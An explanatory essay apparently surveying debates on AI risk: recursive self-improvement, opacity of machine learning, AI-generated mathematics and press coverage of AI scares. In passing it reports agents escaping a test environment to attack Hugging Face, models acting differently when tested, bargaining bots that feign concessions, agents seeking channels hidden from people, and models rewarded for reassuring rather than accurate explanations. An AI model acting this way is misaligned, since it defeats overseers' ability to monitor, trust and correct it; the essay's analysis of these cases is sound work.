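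Two facts weaken this argument. Models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested, so a good record in minor work is less reassuring for a model than for a motor. AI companies are also the first to use their own models. They can give a new model access to code and computers long before any hospital has approved it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a company's evaluation when the attack began. Narayanan and Kapoor's ideas about access and monitoring also apply inside AI companies, but the slow pace of adoption does not.

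In November 2025 they published a joint article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do nearly all human mental work would not be a normal technology if it were built and put to use in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen, which depends a good deal on recursive self-improvement.

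Misra doubts that AI will undergo runaway self-improvement. According to Hír TV, a Hungarian broadcaster, he argues that a program that excels at one task will not necessarily become good at everything else soon after, and that self-improving AI will run into practical limits. He therefore wants people to examine what each program can access, what it may do and when it must ask for approval, and he supports bringing in independent experts.

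Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Recent gains in coding and mathematics owe much to training in which a program checks the answers. A system can improve itself at such tasks because the checks show when it has done better. There is no such check for choosing a promising research question. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, raises a similar problem in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Each AI needs a definition of a better successor, and if each one also revises that definition, later generations may differ greatly from the first. Zittrain takes this to show how hard recursive self-improvement is to start. It would also make the result harder to predict, so it does not ease the worry that machines will end up with goals nobody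 chose.

Salvaggio's main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run experiments and write up their findings without seeing the papers. The papers' human authors then judged the work and rejected both results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would answer the question, and abandoning failed approaches.

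Two papers are a very small sample, and R&D World lists other limits that the researchers acknowledged. The judges had spent months on the same questions and knew that machines had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Some members of the core team had also said publicly that recursive self-improvement is not imminent. The study is decent evidence that the agents tested could not do research alone in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about what their successors will do.

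Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, has tried to put a number on the process. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A model much simpler than his shows what this means. Suppose people make an improvement of size 1, the improved AI then adds a further improvement of size r, that one leads to another of size r², and so on. When r is less than 1, the total is

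1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If the loop is 10 times too weak, r is 0.1 and the total is about 1.11 times what people achieve alone. If it is 5 times too weak, r is 0.2 and the total is 1.25 times. Self-improvement then adds between 11 and 25 per cent, which is useful but far from an explosion. If r reaches 1, the total has no limit.

The weak point is the assumption that r stays the same. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that the work speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI operates much faster than people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replies in the same article that researchers have for years used older models to help build newer ones, and that this has brought minor improvements but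 no big creative leaps.

Salvaggio also reports an estimate that supports Aguirre. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they would previously have in two. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Naam admits he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if he is right, steady progress could produce systems that people cannot control, though they would have more time to prepare.

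### What a hostile machine would have to do

Some sceptics doubt that a machine could kill everyone, even if it turned against people. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they could not rule out extinction, but found that all three routes require human action and that anyone attempting them would face major constraints. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* adds that RAND's conclusion on nuclear weapons depends on present safeguards and might change if governments brought AI into launch decisions.

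In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If a design on paper were enough, he says, developing drugs would be easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that the machine could trick people into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. That would make up for the machine's lack of hands, but many experiments would still fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and a slow plan that needs many helpers gives people more chances to notice it.

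Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be falsifiable. RAND's Michael Vermeer similarly describes forecasts of extinction as prophecies, because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. This is a fair criticism of anyone who announces a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade. It applies less well to the earlier steps of the argument, because researchers can test whether training produces goals nobody chose and whether a system resists attempts to stop it.

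### A sceptical article from 2017

In *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) called the jump from the AI of their time to superintelligence "more than fanciful". One of their main reasons was that almost all recent advances had come from supervised learning on large amounts of labelled data. Most of the world's data has no labels, and they described unsupervised learning as a major unsolved problem.

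That reason no longer holds, because language models get most of their broad knowledge from self-supervised pretraining on huge amounts of unlabelled writing. The article's second reason was that systems were good only at narrow tasks such as recognising images. This is nearly as outdated, since a single model now writes code, translates and answers questions about law. According to the article, there was also no learning system improving itself in a loop of the kind Good described. That is now only partly true. Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision.

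Other points in the article still hold. Dubhashi and Lappin objected to Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, to predict progress in AI. Faster chips have helped AI enormously, but they do not guarantee that its intelligence will grow at the same rate. Dubhashi and Lappin also complained that the case for catastrophe rested on "mere logical possibility", with no credible estimate of the risk. Researchers still have no agreed way to estimate it, although the evidence now includes the behaviour of real systems as well as thought experiments.

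Some sceptics made an exception for work that based its concerns on machine-learning research, and cited a paper by Amodei and colleagues as an example. Amodei now runs Anthropic and wants AI companies to slow their most advanced research.

### Whether the fear is a distraction

Dubhashi and Lappin thought the real threat from AI was to jobs. Zador and LeCun said that worrying about a robot takeover distracts people from weapons, unemployment and inequality. The Los Angeles Times column made a similar argument in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It said such warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centres. It also objected to the phrase "gone rogue", arguing that people had encouraged the agents' behaviour and then stopped watching, so the public should worry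 about those people.

Some critics add that talk of doom is good for business. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told Gulf News that the scenarios are "sci-fi" and that they help the leading laboratories to recruit. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked draft of its prospectus. That warning is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later accuse them of hiding any.

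A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive, and plenty of people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. But in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading laboratories disconcerting and plausible.

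The claim that fear of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured only the public's worries, so the fear could still distract legislators, who have limited time, and newspapers, which have limited space.

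The critics have a stronger case on responsibility. Saying that an AI "escaped" can make an avoidable failure sound unavoidable, when a company chose the test, the safeguards and how closely to watch. Many people who fear such systems would agree, and they call for outside audits and enforceable safety rules for these companies. The two groups disagree about whether better management would be enough. If Misra is right that the Hugging Face attack was only a security failure, better security should prevent the next one. But if the agents had also learned to pursue a goal nobody intended, a more secure test environment would contain them without changing that goal.

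## The view that the danger is not being able to follow the machine

People who fear hostile machines, and the sceptics who answer them, care a great deal about whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned a goal of their own. People who worry about opacity care much less. They fear that doctors, judges, generals and scientists will come to rely on conclusions they cannot examine, even if the machines that produce them are obedient and usually right. Reliability may even make this worse, because people are likely to stop checking a machine that almost never makes mistakes, and so to miss the ones it does make.

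### Kissinger and the end of the Enlightenment

The best-known version of this worry came from outside computer science, in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), an article for *The Atlantic* by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state. Three years earlier, he had heard a conference talk about a program that would soon challenge champions at Go. The talk led him to ask how "self-learning machines" would affect history if they gained knowledge through their own processes and applied it to "ends for which there may be no category of human understanding".

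The title refers to the Enlightenment, when Europeans came to trust reason and evidence over religious authority. In Kissinger's account, the printing press made this possible by letting empirical knowledge spread and replace doctrine. He feared that AI would partly undo this change. People would have more data than ever but find the world more mysterious, because algorithms that interpret observations, he wrote, "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". The philosopher Yuk Hui, in his reply *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (Hui, 2019), took him to mean that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was overtaking that philosophy.

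Kissinger's point about explanation is correct for many systems, but it is less new than he suggested. Sailors relied on tide tables for centuries before Newton explained why tides happen. The tables worked because tides are regular and a sailor could see within hours whether a table was wrong. Much of the argument about opacity depends on how many of the decisions people now hand to AI involve similarly regular patterns and can be checked as quickly.

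Kissinger also compared humanity's position to that of the Incas when they met the Spanish, whose culture they could not understand. The comparison muddles his case because the Spanish came to conquer, and the Incas would have been in danger even if they had understood them perfectly. Kissinger's main worry is that people will stop asking for reasons because nobody can supply them, which could happen without a conqueror.

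### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished three reasons why machines are hard to follow, whereas Kissinger, two years later, wrote as though there were only one. Burrell, a sociologist then at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about systems that sort people and information, such as credit scores, search engines and spam filters. The first reason is that a company or a state deliberately keeps the system secret. The second is that most people cannot read code, even when they are free to look at it. The third comes from machine learning itself, because of the way the algorithms work and the scale on which they have to operate.

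If a bank refuses a woman a loan and treats its scoring formula as a trade secret, a court or a regulator could order the bank to reveal it. If the bank gives her the code and she can't read it, she can hire someone who can. But if the score comes from a large neural network, the expert may have every weight and still be unable to tell her why the bank refused.

Neural networks are hard to follow because facts can combine in so many ways. In an old-fashioned scoring system, a steady job might add 40 points whatever else is true of the applicant, so anyone can see what it contributed. In a neural network, the effect of a steady job may depend on the applicant's age, address and everything else in the file. Thirty yes-or-no facts make 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations. The network's weights determine an answer for every combination without storing a separate rule for each,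 and there may be no short list of reasons that would reproduce those answers.

Burrell's distinction is useful because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure laws can reduce secrecy (see "What the law requires to be disclosed, and how it treats systems that keep learning"), and education or independent auditors can help when the public lacks the skill to understand a system. When experts can't understand it either, the remedy is a simpler model or interpretability research (see "Can people see what a trained system has learned?"). A disclosure law meant to "open the black box" may then produce many documents without explaining how the system works.

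### A narrowing window

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They argue that AI is developing faster than people's understanding of it, so people may be running out of time to make it intelligible. In *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, a philosophical commentary on the editorial, Pettersen (2026) quotes their warning that "without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, we may come to depend on" systems that, in Pettersen's summary, people neither adequately understand nor effectively govern.

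TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up* attributes the warning partly to AI systems now designing and refining other AI systems. This adds to the opacity Burrell described. Developers of today's models cannot read the weights, but they know why they chose a design, which alternatives they tried and what went wrong with them. If an AI makes those choices, people may not understand the design either.

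Horvitz and West also describe a growing imbalance in which AI systems get better at modelling people, including their fears, their uncertainty and their need to belong, while people understand the systems less. This could undermine the most obvious remedy, which is to ask the system to explain itself. Developers train language models partly on which answers people prefer, so an explanation that reassures people would tend to score higher than an accurate one that confuses them. A model that predicts people's reactions well would be better at producing reassuring explanations, and it could learn to do so without any intention to deceive, because its training would reward them.

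Horvitz and West therefore ask researchers and developers to make intelligibility a lasting aim of their work while they still understand enough to make progress, rather than leave it until the systems are finished. The word "window" implies a stronger claim, that a chance missed now will not return, which is hard to establish. People might use later AI systems to explain earlier ones, as Pachocki hopes to use more powerful AI to develop a theory of generalisation, but they would need some reason to believe the explanations.

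### The argument for transparency

These writers differ in tone but make a similar argument. People use the conclusions of AI systems to decide who gets a loan, which patient needs a bed and how to respond to a threat. Some of those conclusions will be wrong, and people who see only the conclusions cannot tell which. Nor can people harmed by a conclusion dispute the reasons for it if nobody has given them any. Qualified people should therefore be able to see how systems used for serious decisions work (technical transparency), and the systems' owners should tell others what they know (legal transparency).

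The argument is weakest where it moves from "people see only the conclusion" to "people cannot tell if it is wrong". People have at least two other ways to tell: they can record how often the system has been right, as the sailors did with their tide tables, or they can check each answer separately, which is sometimes possible without knowing where the answer came from. If either method works well enough, a lack of technical transparency is inconvenient but not very dangerous. Medicine is a good place to test the first method, and mathematics the second.

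### Asthma, pneumonia and the X-ray

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Each model's score was the probability that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The best model, a neural network, scored 0.86. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight, scored 0.77.

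Another of the models, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk. The rule matched the records because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 pneumonia patients without asthma died, but only 5 in every 100 with asthma, thanks to the extra care. If a hospital relied on the model and sent the asthma patients home, 20 in every 100 of them might die.

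The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same kind of records. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might contain other such patterns that nobody knew to look for, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, told this story in a 2015 paper with several colleagues. They presented a newer type of model that adds up a separate curve for each fact and for selected pairs of facts. Doctors can look at each curve and change any that makes no medical sense. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods it was compared with.

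This is strong evidence for technical transparency, but people who read the rule recognized the mistake only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If they hadn't known that, they might have taken the rule for an interesting discovery. Being able to read a model helps people find mistakes in areas they understand, where they need the model least.

A later study by Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from their X-rays alone. On the same scale, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists cannot see race in an X-ray, and the researchers could not find out what the networks were using. Body mass index alone scored only 0.55, and breast density 0.61. The networks could still identify race when the researchers cropped the images or added noise.

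The experiment did not involve diagnosis, so it does not prove that diagnostic systems use race. But it does mean that a hospital cannot keep race out of a diagnostic model by deleting it from the records, because the images contain it in a form that people cannot see. If past doctors missed a disease more often in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn to repeat the error. A hospital could discover this without examining the model's inner workings, by comparing how often the model misses the disease in each group, but working out what to change would be much harder.

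Both cases, incidentally, involve supervised learning, so a rule against learning without labels would have prevented neither problem.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that critics of opaque medical AI hold it to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilize moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Experienced doctors often judge patients' conditions using associations they could not fully put into words. London argued that some patients will die unnecessarily if a hospital rejects a more accurate system because nobody can explain it.

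He added that explanations have done a good deal of harm in medicine. For years surgeons removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease coming back, until trials showed the theory was false. Theories also suggested that large doses of vitamins would protect people against cancer. But in one trial, smokers and others at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more cancer than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Both treatments had a convincing rationale, so insisting on one would not have ruled them out.

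London also read the asthma case differently. From its data, the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. He thought that readable models might even encourage such mistakes, because people who can see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause. He proposed testing each system on the exact task doctors will use it for and forbidding any other use.

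This objection defeats the view that nobody should ever rely on what they cannot explain. But it depends on the tested thing staying the same and on people being able to test it on enough cases, two conditions that aspirin meets and many AI systems do not.

The arithmetic for the second condition is fairly simple. If a system makes a serious error with probability p in each case, its chance of making none in n separate cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. So if a system has handled 3,000 patients without a serious error, its users can be reasonably confident that its serious error rate is below one in 1,000. Hospitals see enough patients for this test, but a general does not have 3,000 nuclear attacks on which to test whether a machine can recognise the start of one, a difficulty Wiener saw in 1960.

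The calculation also assumes that the next patient resembles the last 3,000. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1950, but a model may behave differently when the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer releases a new version a few months later. A system that keeps learning after release is no longer quite the one that passed the trial. Using the pneumonia model would itself have changed the conditions, by moving asthma patients out of intensive care. Further tests on old records would have missed the effect of this change, because the asthma patients in those records had also been in intensive care. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed it, and some patients might have died during that trial.

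London asked for trials of that kind, and for continued checks as conditions in the clinic change, so this reply limits his argument more than it refutes it. His argument still holds for a system that reads one type of scan under supervision, but it is much weaker for an agent that does a hundred different jobs. Similarly, the review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

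A doctor also cannot learn from a system's track record whether the patient in front of her is an exception. Suppose a system with an excellent record puts a patient's risk at 3 per cent, and she knows that he stopped taking his tablets last week. If she can see that the estimate assumes he is still taking them, she knows to raise it. If she can't see what the estimate is based on, she has no sensible way to combine it with her own judgement and has to choose between the two.

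### What four grandmasters learned

Kissinger worried about knowledge for which people have no category. AlphaZero is a natural place to look for such knowledge because it never studied a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did so in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which *PNAS* published in 2025.

The researchers searched the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network for patterns that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it had considered and rejected. Each pattern might represent a chess idea. They discarded the ideas that already appeared in human play and those that a second program could not learn from examples. For each remaining idea, they picked chess positions that illustrated it especially well.

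Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of these positions, to set a baseline. Next they studied positions alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four did better at the end than at the beginning. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack, but that people can learn it.

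The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the second goes further than the evidence. The researchers had already discarded the ideas that another program could not learn, so the grandmasters saw only the teachable part of what AlphaZero had learned. The study also had only four participants, and some of their improvement may have come from practising on an unfamiliar type of puzzle. Still, it refutes the claim that whatever a machine learns by itself must be beyond human understanding. It suggests that opacity depends partly on how much effort people put into understanding the machine. Researchers had to design a new method, and some of the best chess players in the world had to study the results, to recover a handful of ideas about a board game with fixed rules.

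### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to trust a machine nobody understands, because a proof is either valid or invalid. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, on subjects from number theory to the mathematics of fluids. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

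Checking an answer is different from understanding it. Anyone can check that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 by multiplying, but that doesn't show how somebody found the two factors. One explanation is that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100, so it is 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) like any difference of two squares. Somebody who understands this can also factor 8,091 in her head, as 90² − 3², or 87 × 93, which checking the first answer would not have helped her do.

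For some of the manuscripts, OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof must spell out every step, and the software rejects any step that does not follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gives the number as 300 in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The two figures agree if each manuscript has one main result.

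Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that the company revised fourteen other manuscripts. Seventeen out of 722 is not a bad record for unreviewed work, but it counts only the errors people found in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

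Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but the proof may still not show what people think it does. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but mistakenly defines "even" as "divisible by 4". Lean will accept a proof of her theorem, because the sum of two multiples of 4 is a multiple of 4. But the proof doesn't cover a sum like 6 + 10, where neither number is divisible by 4. A person has to read the definitions to find the mistake.

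Something like this has already happened with far harder mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, no computer has checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper, and the checked argument exists only as code.

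A second dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous unsolved problem. Some of the physicists who reviewed the proof for the company affirmed the result. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence. Roughly, it shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties the theory needs, and the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes such a solution. Only people who understand the subject can settle the dispute, because if the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even with every line of the Lean code correct.

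Those people are having trouble reading the papers. A senior colleague of Lee's found a solution to one of his favourite problems among them but could not make sense of the manuscript. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, according to Infobae, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at credited other authors better than before. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, which it called "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be wrong too, and she would need to understand the proof to know.

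Some of this opacity is the ordinary kind that Burrell called secrecy. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. It did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, and nobody outside the company can run the model. Sutherland wants it to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. A reader who cannot follow a proof might still reasonably trust a system that is nearly always right, but she needs to see the failures to know how often it is right.

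Mathematicians have long expected more from one another than a valid proof. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that advises on such releases, says that anyone who publishes a paper should understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Someone who prompts an AI may now be unable to do any of these things. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, but OpenAI declined. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

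Some of this may be a profession defending its territory. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, welcomed the release as the beginning of a new era. Mathematicians have also previously accepted a proof they could not follow line by line. In 1976 two of them used a computer to work through the many cases needed to show that four colours are enough for any map, and others later confirmed the proof with software similar to Lean. People now know that the theorem is true, though many still feel they do not know why.

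The difference today is how much there is to absorb. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the company's model, which began training on 28 August 2026, had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, at a speed that surprised the company's own mathematicians. Journals can take years to review a single long paper. The advisory group therefore called the October release the start of the work of human understanding, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops where people can do some of that work.

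Other people are using more AI to speed up the work. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, several groups had set AI agents to turn it into documents people could read. This may help a great deal, but Lean can check only the proof, not whether the explanation is faithful to it. A reader who wants to know that still has to understand the mathematics.

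## How the fear is presented in the press, in politics and in polls

Most people hear about AI from news reports and politicians rather than from research papers. A reporter with one sentence to explain a training method may write that a machine "taught itself" a skill or "escaped" from a test. These verbs are short and vivid, but they suggest that the machine wanted something. In each case below, something unusual did happen, and the public account was partly right.

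### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech tried to build chatbots that could bargain. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but the players value the individual items differently and cannot see each other's values. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

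The bots first learned by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people, which made them fluent but too willing to compromise. The researchers then had them practise by reinforcement learning, with points as the reward. The reward did not favour English, and when both bots updated their weights, they drifted away from it. According to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), one bot's message, "i i can i i i everything else", meant that it would take three items and leave the rest. To prevent the drift, the researchers froze one bot's weights and trained the other with one update from the human dialogues after every four from bargaining.

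The paper came out in June, and the alarmed coverage followed about six weeks later. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots that invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected other examples, including an Australian channel's "artificial intelligence emergency". Gadgets 360 described the bots as "defying codes provided" in *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand*.

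The reports were right that the bots had developed a shorthand that nobody designed and outsiders could not read. But the bots had not defied anyone, because nobody had told them to keep to English. Facebook did not stop the work out of fear, either. Sneha (2017) reported in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained within days that the team had reprogrammed the bots to keep to English. The team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a private language was no use for that.

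The reporters also missed a more troubling result in the same paper, a bargaining tactic that nobody had designed. In one negotiation, a bot that valued only the hats asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books, which were worthless to it, as though this were a concession. It finished with all 10 of its points. Before sending a message, this bot simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidates and chose the one with the highest average score.

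Lewis and colleagues also described their bots in human terms, writing that they had "learnt to deceive". The experiment showed that asking for worthless items could raise the score, but not that the bot had any idea what its partner believed. The bot made a deal in only 57 per cent of its conversations with people, who often walked away from its repeated demands. Counting the failures, it averaged 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.7 of a bot that only imitated people.

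The secret-language story returned in early 2026 with Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents may post. Some agents appeared to ask for encrypted channels where people could not read their messages, and several websites presented this as a conspiracy. Kahn points out that the models behind these agents had frozen weights, so they were not learning from the forum. They had probably picked up the idea from science fiction and from people on other forums who ask to talk in private. One researcher examined the three most widely shared screenshots. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

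Batra suspects that the agents' training text included coverage of his experiment. But Kahn says that agents with access to people's computers could do real damage even if they are only imitating a plot. He also thinks that agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and made to cooperate, might well develop private languages, as they have in several experiments. In that case, the 2017 headlines could describe a real problem in monitoring AI, though still not a rebellion.

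### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

PaLM, a Google language model, learned by predicting text, and nobody trained it specifically to translate. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated it in 2022, he said it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", according to BuzzFeed News.

On 16 April 2023, Scott Pelley of the American television programme 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google program had adapted "on its own" to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know" (transcript in CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). James Manyika, a Google vice-president, added that after very little prompting the program could translate all of Bengali. Quartz then repeated that the program had taught itself the language.

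Pelley was wrong about the training. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training data, according to Google's own paper. The data came to 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali, the equivalent of hundreds of books.

Pichai was wrong about the parallel sentences. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's training data for translations included by accident. Their software labelled the language of each word, picked out passages that mixed English with another language, and looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. It found 43,046 Bengali–English pairs, and thousands of pairs for each of the 44 languages in the search.

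The study also explains Manyika's remark about prompting. When the researchers asked PaLM to translate English sentences and labelled the target language "Bengali" in English, only about two-thirds of its answers were in Bengali. When they wrote the language's name in Bengali, 99.5 per cent were, and with five sample translations, all of them were. A few words of prompting could not have taught PaLM Bengali, so it must already have learned the language, and the clearer prompts made it more likely to use it.

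Google told BuzzFeed News that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali text. It said PaLM had learned to translate and answer questions without being trained to do either, which is easier to defend. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the translations that were in the training data by accident, and scored them in BLEU, which measures agreement with human translations on a 100-point scale. For well-represented languages such as French, removing these translations lowered the score of a model with 1 billion weights by 7.4 points when it translated into English. With 8 billion weights, the score fell by only 2 or 3 points. Larger models may therefore depend less on such examples, although PaLM is far larger still, with 540 billion weights.

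60 Minutes could have truthfully reported that a model trained to continue text also became a translator. The claim that it taught itself a language it had never seen is different and much stranger. Manyika offered a sensible correction in the same broadcast, saying of such systems that "there's nobody there". According to The Daily Beast, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute nevertheless hoped that somebody would use the segment as a case study in how not to cover AI.

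### The wave of September 2026

The events behind the coverage of September 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (see "Do learning systems form goals nobody gave them?"). Anthropic and Meta then checked their own tests and found breaches they had not known about. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow AI development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

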